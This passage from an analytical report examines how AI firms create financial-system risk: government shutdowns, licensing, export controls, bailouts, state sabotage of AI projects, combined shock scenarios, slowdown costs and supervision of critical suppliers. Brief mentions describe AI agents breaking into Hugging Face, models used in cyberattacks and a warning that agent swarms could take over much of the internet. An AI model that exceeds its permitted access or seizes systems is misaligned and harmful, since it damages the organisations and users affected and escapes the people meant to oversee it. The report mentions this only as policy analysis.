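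The government gained from the episode. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove adds that the threat of another shutdown could have hindered the listing, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

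The harm from such orders depends on how long they last. A 20% loss of sales for 19 days is about 1% of a year's revenue. If the order had lasted a year, Anthropic would have lost 20% of that revenue while still owing its suppliers for computing, and lenders to those suppliers would have begun to worry.

### A voluntary review that companies find hard to refuse

Earlier in June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence, and argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

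Companies have treated the request as more than an invitation. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this process should not "become the long-term default". On the same day the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing regime, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6.

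According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

Governments have good reason to conduct some form of review. If a model can break into hardened networks, officials need time to warn banks and utilities before criminals can use it. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. Critics object mostly to the lack of rules. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that can block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, and that these could extend beyond security to what a model may say.

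Secrecy also creates a problem for shareholders. An official who knows that the government will delay a model has information that could move the share price of a $1.5 trillion company. If the government published its review process, investors could at least estimate how long a review would take and what would cause a refusal. Without that information, an analyst has to treat each release date as uncertain and ask how much of the company's expected growth depends on it.

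### Controls on chips and China's draft list

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules often. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then let sales resume that summer. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue. These payments give the government a financial reason to allow exports that it has described as a security risk. The rule changes also make Nvidia's Chinese sales hard to forecast, since one decision can add or remove billions of dollars.

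On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a Chinese company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

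The draft works in almost the opposite way to the American order in June. Washington cut off a service that ran on Anthropic's computers, so every user lost it at once. A bank that has downloaded a Chinese model keeps its copy whatever Beijing decides, though it might get the next version later or not at all. The downloaded model is therefore safer for continuity over days and weeks, but it could become a security problem over several years if nobody is allowed to export fixes.

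*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic has told investors the US might restrict its dealings with Chinese customers and Beijing might limit access to American models in return. Anthropic's direct loss would probably be small because it does not offer Claude in China and, in September 2025, also barred Chinese-controlled companies. Nvidia and other chip companies have much more at stake.

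### Whether governments would rescue an AI company

A backstop is a government's stated or expected promise to cover losses or keep a firm running. The idea became a public controversy on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure. She said it would lower interest costs and let the company borrow more against its chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had "muddied the point".

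The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions.

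The retraction was narrower than it sounded. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had also written to the White House asking it to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. These measures would not save OpenAI from insolvency, but public money would still cover part of the cost of the build-out.

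The nearest precedent for a public stake is Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By the end of the year the shares were worth about $37 each, so taxpayers had a large paper profit.

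The US government's stake in Intel is good evidence that it will own part of a technology company it considers vital, but weaker evidence that it would rescue an AI laboratory. Intel was losing money but was not about to fail. Its factories would also be very hard to replace, whereas a laboratory's main assets are its model files and its staff, who can leave.

Lockheed, a major maker of military aircraft, nearly failed in 1971 because of a civilian airliner. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans, in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government earned fees. An AI firm could similarly get into financial trouble over commercial data centres while the military depended on its models.

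Supporters of a rescue can point to the government's dependence on AI firms. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, even though it chose the timing and Anthropic was still operating. In a sudden failure it might have only days, as might hospitals and banks. A bankrupt laboratory's model files would also be valuable to foreign intelligence services, and the security staff who guard them might be among the first to leave. If one failure made lenders abandon the whole industry, a government guarantee might cost less than the resulting credit crunch.

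The main argument against government guarantees of AI firms' debt is moral hazard: people take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. Suppose a laboratory borrows $10 billion, and lenders see a 10% chance each year that it will default and cost them 60% of the money. They need about $600 million a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. With a free government guarantee, they can charge almost nothing extra. The laboratory saves about $600 million a year, taxpayers take on the same expected loss, and data centres that were too risky to build now look profitable. If lenders expect a rescue, the effect is similar even if nobody has promised one.

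Sacks's argument is persuasive if one laboratory fails because of its own mistakes, but much less so if investors lose faith in all the laboratories at once, since rivals would be short of money too. Ruling out a rescue is also easier during a boom than in a crisis. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. That September officials let Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued AIG the next day.

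A government can rescue an AI lab without saving its shareholders. It could pay for the lab's computing for a few months while the owners and lenders took their losses, which would protect users with less moral hazard. Such a plan works best if someone prepares it before the lab fails.

Governments might also take control of a healthy company. Claw Times, summarising a report in *The Atlantic*, describes options ranging from utility-style regulation to full nationalisation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Investors who count on a government rescue should consider this risk, because a government that thinks a laboratory is too important to fail may also think it too important to remain privately owned. An analyst should first work out the losses without a rescue, then show separately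 what a rescue would change.

### Foreign governments as investors

Foreign governments own stakes in several AI labs, mostly through sovereign wealth funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's fund invested in an earlier round. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it.

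Anthropic had been reluctant to take Gulf money. In a memo to staff that *WIRED* published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that he was unhappy that the money would probably enrich dictators. But he thought a company could hardly stay at the frontier without such large sums, and that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit.

A minority stake usually gives a state fund little formal power. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign purchases and recommend that the president block them. It scrutinizes purchases most closely when the buyer gains control, a board seat or access to secret technical information. Anthropic's ordinary shares carry so few votes that a foreign fund could buy many shares without gaining influence over the company.

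Informal influence is harder to measure. Gulf governments supply capital, land and cheap energy for data centres, and they want American chips in return. A laboratory that hopes to raise another $10 billion from a state fund has a reason not to offend the government that owns it. Gulf funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it blocked much of the oil and gas trade that Gulf states depend on. If those states needed their savings at home just as other investors were losing interest, a laboratory could lose several large backers at once. An analyst should therefore group state investors by region when testing whether a laboratory could raise more money.

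### Whether rivals would sabotage AI projects

Besides acting as customers, regulators or owners of AI firms, states might sabotage AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state might try to build AI so capable that it could dominate every other country. Its rivals would fear that the project would succeed or that its makers would lose control of it. Because either outcome would threaten their survival, they would sabotage the project before it finished.

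Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI projects. The state would begin with spying, then might have insiders quietly damage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If each state knows that others can do this, none has much reason to race for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the ladder explicit and put large data centres far from cities.

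Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival's project is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors who had been following the industry closely. A state might miss a dangerous project, or misread the signs and attack a harmless one.

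Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage would have to come before any attack, based on a guess, and could start the war it was meant to prevent. A leader may well doubt that a rival would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to stop a training run.

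Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, yet Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI laboratory can copy its model files to other sites and start again. Hendrycks replied that deterrence has never required certainty that sabotage would succeed, and that a real chance of losing years of work could be enough to make a government negotiate.

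The argument is more convincing about motives than about stability. States have obvious reasons to spy on one another's AI projects and perhaps to interfere with them, and AI is making cyberattacks cheaper. But these facts do not show that the threat of sabotage would keep relations between states stable. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres show that a state will attack such sites in wartime, but not that it would do so to slow AI research.

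Even occasional sabotage would matter to investors, because shareholders who pay for a small chance of enormous profits are betting on the outcome that rivals have most reason to prevent. Lenders have a more immediate need to find out whether a tenant must keep paying rent after a state destroys a building they have financed, since ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war.

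## Testing shocks that pass through several channels at once

The war that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf also raised oil prices and interest rates. An analyst who had assessed the risks of cloud outages and falling share prices separately might have judged each correctly but missed that one event could cause both. Analysts still have to estimate how often problems in different channels would coincide and how much worse the losses would be when they did.

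### Why separate assessments can understate the danger

Suppose a serious cyberattack and a crash in AI shares each have a 10% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, both happen in 10% × 10% = 1% of years. If an attack raises the chance of a crash to 40%, both happen in 10% × 40% = 4% of years, or once in 25 years instead of once in 100.

Neither event has become more common, but more of the crashes now come in the same year as an attack. As a result, the share of years with at least one of the two falls from 19% to 16%, and those years are worse on average because more of them include both.

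A link between the two events may also raise the average loss. Suppose either event alone costs $50 billion. If the two together cost $100 billion, the average is $10 billion a year whether or not they are linked. But suppose they cost $300 billion together, because banks that have lost money on shares can't lend to banks that the attack has cut off. The link then raises the average from $12 billion to $18 billion a year.

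There is some evidence that attacks do more harm in bad times. Banks make many of their payments out of money they receive the same day. If an attack stops a large bank from sending payments but not from receiving them, cash piles up there and other banks run short. In an earlier study, three economists then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York simulated this for each of the five most active US banks and found significant effects on 38% of the network on average. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) found that the potential damage was consistently greater when financial conditions were poor. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic it was about 50% greater than in the rest of 2020, because payments were more concentrated and banks had less cash to spare during the day. No such attack took place, so these are estimates, but they help quantify the harm that Danielsson's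 double coincidence could do.

Two shocks can also coincide because something else causes both. In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Baker and Lee (2026) built an index of the US financial system's vulnerability to cyberattacks and found that geopolitical risk was one of the factors that moved it. A war can bring more hacking and higher oil prices in the same month, although neither causes the other. Stopping an attack may also prevent a crash if the attack would have caused it, but not if a war causes both.

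In July 2026 the Bank of England said it was particularly concerned that several weaknesses "could crystallise simultaneously". These were high share prices, government debt, risky lending and the growing use of borrowed money in stock markets, and the Bank thought this had become more likely since December. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2026 I* (2026) warned of the same risk and added that many governments now have less money to respond with.

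Neither central bank gave a probability, and the Bank of England mostly modelled the shocks one at a time. Its staff calculated the effects of a 45% fall in US shares and found that British banks had already passed tests at least as severe. Government bond markets kept working in that scenario, and the Bank considered cyberattacks in separate scenarios. Its concern about a combined shock is therefore a well-informed judgement rather than a result of its modelling.

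### A combined scenario in six steps

The following illustrative scenario uses invented dates and amounts. It involves a listed AI laboratory worth $1.4 trillion, with sales of $5 billion a month, and a small cloud company that depends on AI customers.

| Date | What happens | Usual delay after the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Criminals use the laboratory's newest model to break into a software supplier that 200 banks share, and payments stop for three days | |
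| 5 March | The US government orders the laboratory to withdraw the model | Days to weeks |
| From 5 March | The laboratory loses 30% of its sales for two months, or $3 billion | Hours |
| 8 March | Its shares fall by 35%, and chip designers and cloud companies fall too | Hours to days |
| October | The cloud company can't renew a $4 billion loan | Months to years |
| Early 2028 | The cloud company cuts its security team and keeps old equipment it had meant to replace | The next yearly budget |

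An attack makes a restriction more likely but not automatic. The government's order in June 2026 shows that officials can act within days on a warning alone. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, OpenAI still released a stronger model within months. Investigators may need weeks to establish which model the criminals used, and if anyone can download that model, it can't be withdrawn. Officials might also decide to block only a few accounts.

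Many customers pay for what they use, so the restriction would reduce sales the same day, but the drop might not last. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after the June order, and CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription business after its faulty update in 2024. Customers who do leave will probably move to a rival, which then needs the extra computing, so the industry as a whole may lose very little. The link between the restriction and lost revenue is much stronger if the order covers several laboratories at once.

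The best evidence that lost revenue leads to falling shares is from 4 December 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) describes the reaction. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one trading day in Tokyo. By early afternoon in New York, Nvidia was down 7.6% and CoreWeave 11.8%.

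But most other US shares rose that day, and the S&P 500 lost only 1.4%. Nvidia was also in trouble over advanced chips that had ended up in China. Anthropic was down just 1% after briefly reaching its highest price since listing, perhaps because investors thought it was winning OpenAI's customers. Bad news about one laboratory clearly affects its suppliers and backers within hours, but on this evidence it doesn't drag down the whole market.

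**From falling shares to refinancing trouble.** A lower share price takes no cash from a company, so it may have no effect until the company has to raise money. In 2012 Heitor Almeida and three colleagues compared US companies whose long-term debt happened to fall due just after the credit crisis began in August 2007 with similar companies whose debt fell due later. The first group cut investment by much more, and the difference was about a third of what they had been investing before.

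The delay therefore depends on when the debt matures. The Bank of England found that most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, so the link would not hold for many borrowers. That may change, because JPMorgan expects AI chips to need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years, and loans on chips fall due sooner. Risky borrowers also owe a large part of the new debt. AI companies accounted for 41% of US high-yield bonds sold in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing.

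The link from refinancing trouble to weaker security has the least evidence behind it. In 2016 Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injuries at US workplaces rose when companies had more debt or less cash coming in, which suggests that managers economise on safety when money is short. Cyber security may be different. Equifax, a credit bureau, spent more than $1 billion on technology and security after hackers stole the records of about 147 million people in 2017. An attack gives a company strong reason to spend more, but a company facing only a higher interest bill may well spend less.

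If security does get worse, the last step makes the first more likely to happen again. Budgets change once a year, so the loop is slow and would add more to the next crisis than to this one.

Running the same steps in a different order is useful because the effect of a shock can depend on when it happens. A three-day payment failure in March would come while the cloud company's loan was still in place, but the same failure in October, on the day the loan falls due, could make the company miss a repayment it had the money to make.

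### Whether dependence on AI growth makes a slowdown harder

So far the danger has come from AI firms losing money. The link also runs in the other direction, because slowing AI development for safety's sake would cost investors and governments money, so they may resist it.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, but President Trump rejected it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was not rushing to act either.

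Many people have money at stake. According to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI had been the main reason for the past year's rise in share prices. The Bank of England points out that investors also expect AI to raise growth and so make public debts easier to bear. If they changed their minds, highly indebted governments might also have to pay more to borrow.

*Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, as saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Sacks attributed 75% of US growth in the first quarter to AI. In official figures, computers, software and research contributed a similar share, 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth.

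That overestimates AI's contribution. Much of the software and research is unrelated to AI, and many of the computers come from abroad, so statisticians subtract them as imports. If imports made up a third of the 1.52 points, the rest would be about half of growth. A slowdown also wouldn't stop all the spending. Laboratories could train new models less often while customers' use of existing models kept growing.

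The reverse valuation gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would reduce the laboratory's value. Investors value the laboratory at $1.4 trillion because they expect it to earn $90 billion a year in five years. If it reaches that profit a year late and they still want a 10% annual return, it is worth $1.4 trillion ÷ 1.1, or about $1.27 trillion, which is 9% less. A two-year delay lowers the value by 17%. Fixed commitments add to the loss, because the laboratory must pay for the computing it has ordered even if its models are late. Each new commitment therefore raises the cost of delaying a model as a precaution.

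Investors briefly considered the possibility of a slowdown on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that an index of chip companies fell by almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. The analyst Gil Luria explained that hyperscalers could stop building data centres and live off those they already had. A slowdown would therefore destroy some profit and shift some from chip designers to their customers, although the hyperscalers' signed leases limit their potential savings. The price moves are only weak evidence about a real slowdown, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and oil prices and bond yields were rising at the same time.

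Some critics think the leading laboratories would profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and argues against letting the industry police itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compares the proposal to a moat. The analyst Dan Ives instead expected rivals to use the time to catch up. The outcome depends on who slows, because the leader would keep its position under a limit on every laboratory but lose it by pausing alone.

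Some argue that investors would lose more from an accident than from all these costs. Trent quotes Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Boeing's 737 MAX is a precedent from aviation. The company hurried the plane to market to compete with Airbus, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the rest for well over a year, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion.

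Suppose an accident would cut the laboratory's value by 60%, through lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. A one-year delay that costs 9% of the laboratory's value pays off for its shareholders if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 15 percentage points (9 ÷ 60), which is a demanding condition. But much of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and other victims, and shareholders who own only the laboratory have no financial reason to count it. A pension fund that also owns shares in the banks has a reason to count the banks' losses, so it should accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

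The disagreement is about how far a delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has a good estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends heavily on what developers and governments do. That makes a large reduction possible, but it doesn't show that a delay would cause one.

Stock-market investors don't seem to prevent every training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Anthropic's delay on 30 November, 11 days after the company listed, and its shares reached a new high that week. This is weak evidence, because it is a single delay that came during a run of good news.

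On balance, dependence on AI growth makes a slowdown more economically damaging and gives chip designers, builders and their lenders a strong reason to lobby against one. The US government mainly cites a different obstacle. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the president's refusal to competition with China, which would remain even if AI companies had no debt. Garekar also thinks significant legislation is unlikely before a major incident. *After the AI Crash* (2026) warns that the economy's reliance on AI investment, together with opaque financing, could make a correction resemble 2008. A sudden halt after an accident would be more likely to cause such a correction than a gradual slowdown beforehand.

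### Double counting and persuasive stories

Combined scenarios make it easy to count one loss twice. In the scenario above, the laboratory loses $3 billion of sales and $490 billion of market value. These figures should not be added, because the lost sales caused part of the fall in market value. Similarly, if the cloud company defaults and a private credit fund loses $1 billion, the fund's investors lose that same $1 billion. An analyst should enter each loss once, against whoever finally bears it, and record intermediate losses in a separate column to show how the shock spread.

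An analyst can also count an amplifier twice, which is harder to notice. If the analyst bases the estimated fall in share prices on past crashes, that estimate already includes the effect of forced selling. Subtracting another 10% for margin calls would count that effect again.

The other common mistake is to treat a convincing story as a likely one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Adding the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine.

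Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check. Suppose the attack has a 20% chance of happening in a given year, and the five later steps have chances of 30%, 50%, 50%, 30% and 40%, each assuming that the step before has happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then about 0.2% a year, or once in 550 years. If the true chances are all one and a half times as high, the result is 2%, or once in about 50 years. Because errors of this size in all six guesses change the result elevenfold, neither figure is reliable enough to publish as a forecast.

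Neither figure is the chance of a crisis, since a price war or a blockade of Taiwan could also leave the cloud company unable to renew its loan. The multiplication is more useful for comparing remedies. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole sequence, so the analyst can look for the step whose chance is easiest to reduce.

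## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

The step that looks easiest to prevent in a scenario may be one that nobody has the power to change. For example, no financial regulator can make a small cloud company keep its security team. So for each safeguard, an analyst should record which weakness it reduces, who could impose it, what it costs and what would be different a year later if it worked.

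| Safeguard | Weakness it reduces | Who could impose it | Main cost | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure of leases and guarantees | Investors can't tell who owes what | Securities regulators and accounting bodies | Staff time; some commercial secrecy | Totals from borrowers' and lenders' records agree |
| Limits and capital for concentrated lending | Large bank losses on linked borrowers | Bank supervisors | Dearer loans | Direct loans fall without an equal rise in loans to funds |
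| Liquidity rules for funds | A rush to withdraw money | Fund regulators | Slower or dearer withdrawals | Steady withdrawals in a bad month |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Outages that many firms share | EU supervisory authorities; the UK Treasury and regulators | Compliance work and fees | Shorter outages, fewer of them with a known cause |
| Tested substitutes | Dependence on one supplier | Banks and their supervisors | A second contract | The time a real switch takes in a drill |
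| Shared access to models for defence | Flaws that defenders find too late | AI laboratories; governments that control exports | More places from which access can leak | Repairs installed before attacks begin |
| Continuity plans for AI firms | A service that ends with its owner's money | Lawmakers; large customers | Idle cash | Another company runs the model in a drill |

### Disclosure of leases and guarantees

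Large US companies already publish many of the figures in the notes to their accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors used these to rebuild the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion total. But collecting the figures takes a lot of reading, and the notes seldom show which debts a commitment supports. Until 2020 the SEC made most listed companies publish a single table of their debts, leases and purchase commitments, sorted by when the payments fell due. It dropped the requirement because most of the figures appeared elsewhere in the accounts.

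Restoring the table would take little effort. It would be more useful with a row for guarantees and a column for the debt that each commitment helps to repay. Companies could reasonably object to disclosing what they pay for chips, but yearly totals would reveal little about those prices.

Debts owed by unlisted developers and small cloud companies are harder to trace, because most of them publish no accounts in the United States. Supervisors can instead ask banks, insurers and funds what they have lent to these companies.

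### Limits and capital for concentrated lending

Global standards cap a bank's exposure to one borrower or group of connected borrowers at 25% of its tier 1 capital. Two companies normally count as connected if one gets at least half its income from the other. Suppose a bank with $40 billion of tier 1 capital lends $6 billion to a small cloud company and $5 billion to a developer that gets 60% of its income from renting sites to that company. Each loan is below the $10 billion cap, but together they exceed it.

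The cap doesn't limit a bank's total lending to 20 unconnected AI borrowers that each owe it 5% of its capital. To address that risk, a supervisor can require banks to hold more capital against their exposure to the whole sector. An extra five percentage points on the largest US banks' $1 trillion of AI-related exposure would be $50 billion. That would cover the entire loss in the milder illustration earlier, in which a tenth of borrowers defaulted, and about a fifth of the $240 billion loss in the harsher one.

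The extra capital makes loans more expensive to fund. On a $1 billion loan, the bank would fund $50 million more with shareholders' money. If shareholders want a return eight percentage points above the bank's borrowing cost, the loan costs the bank another $4 million a year, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate if the bank passes it on. A borrower who can get a loan from a private credit fund may well go there instead.

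In 2013 US regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to heavily indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found in 2018 that banks cut back, but that non-banks lent more, using money borrowed from banks. Two of the regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025, partly because it had pushed lending to lenders they didn't regulate. A capital rule for AI debt therefore has to cover banks' loans to funds as well as their loans to developers. A supervisor who tracked only the loans to developers would see them fall and think the rule had worked, even if banks were still funding developers indirectly.

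### Liquidity rules for funds

Investors have less reason to rush out of a fund if leaving early gains them nothing. Suppose investors withdraw $100 million from a $1 billion bond fund, and the fund loses 2% on the bonds it sells to pay them. Normally the remaining investors bear that $2 million loss. With swing pricing, the fund adjusts its share price so that those who leave receive $98 million. Dunhong Jin and three colleagues found in 2022 that funds using this kind of pricing had smaller withdrawals in times of stress.

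EU rules that took effect in April 2026 require managers of open-ended funds to choose at least two tools for handling withdrawals, such as notice periods, fees or swing pricing. Under the same rules, open-ended funds that mainly make loans may hold at most €1.75 of assets for each euro of investors' money, which limits how much they can borrow. In the United States, the SEC proposed compulsory swing pricing in 2022 but left it out of the rules it adopted in 2024.

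None of this helps with hedge funds, whose overnight loans are the more urgent danger. If a lender requires a 2% cushion, a fund can hold at most $50 of Treasury bonds for each dollar of its own money, but US officials have found that many lenders require none. The SEC has ordered dealers to put most such loans through a clearing house, which collects collateral from both sides. In 2025, the SEC postponed the deadline to June 2027.

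### How the EU and Britain oversee critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and report major incidents. According to Campagne (2026), in *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call*, firms must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of detecting it, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one within a month.

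DORA also covers some of the suppliers themselves. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, use the registers to find suppliers that many firms rely on. They consider how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical work and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also lists the European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them.

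One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day.

But the authority cannot order a supplier to follow a recommendation. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. That threat is not very credible against a cloud company that hundreds of banks would need months to leave. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also report doubt about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers. The team is also small, with about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each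 supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and two other regulators. The three regulators then oversee these suppliers jointly and can write and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Formally, this power is stronger than the EU's, but it covers only the systemic services a supplier sells to British finance.

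The designations of the first four critical third parties, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The Treasury included BlackRock because many institutions run their investments on its Aladdin software.

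Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers under both regimes. That limits the danger that they will relax because somebody official is watching.

The EU authorities' first annual report attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The ECB found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a supplier (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). These shares could serve as a starting point for measuring progress, but neither is enough by itself, because it would also fall if banks' own systems failed more often. Hours of lost service would be a better measure.

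### Whether the regimes should cover AI laboratories

Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google is on both through its cloud business. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating AI companies as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The committee had also accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden rejected that accusation on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

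The EU may act first. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A supplier can apply to join without waiting to be chosen, but there is no timetable for designating any laboratory.

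Banks' growing reliance on outside AI is a good argument for inclusion. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they knew such systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

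The best argument against designating an AI laboratory as a critical provider is that it may not be hard to replace, though that depends on whether banks keep a fallback such as their old fraud rules. Overseers also already have some indirect reach over laboratories. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that they could examine a supplier's subcontractors through its subcontracting procedures, which would help where a bank uses a laboratory's model through a designated cloud provider.

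### When a second supplier is worth paying for

Suppose a bank can keep a working copy of its payment system with a second cloud company for $20 million a year. The expected loss it avoids each year is

p × q × (L − M)

where p is the yearly chance of an outage lasting several days, q is the chance that the second supplier works when the bank needs it, L is the bank's loss without a substitute and M is its loss with one. If L is $400 million, M is $40 million and q is 80%, the second supplier saves an average of $288 million per outage.

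| Chance of a long outage each year | Expected loss avoided | Net result after paying $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.9 million | –$17.1 million |
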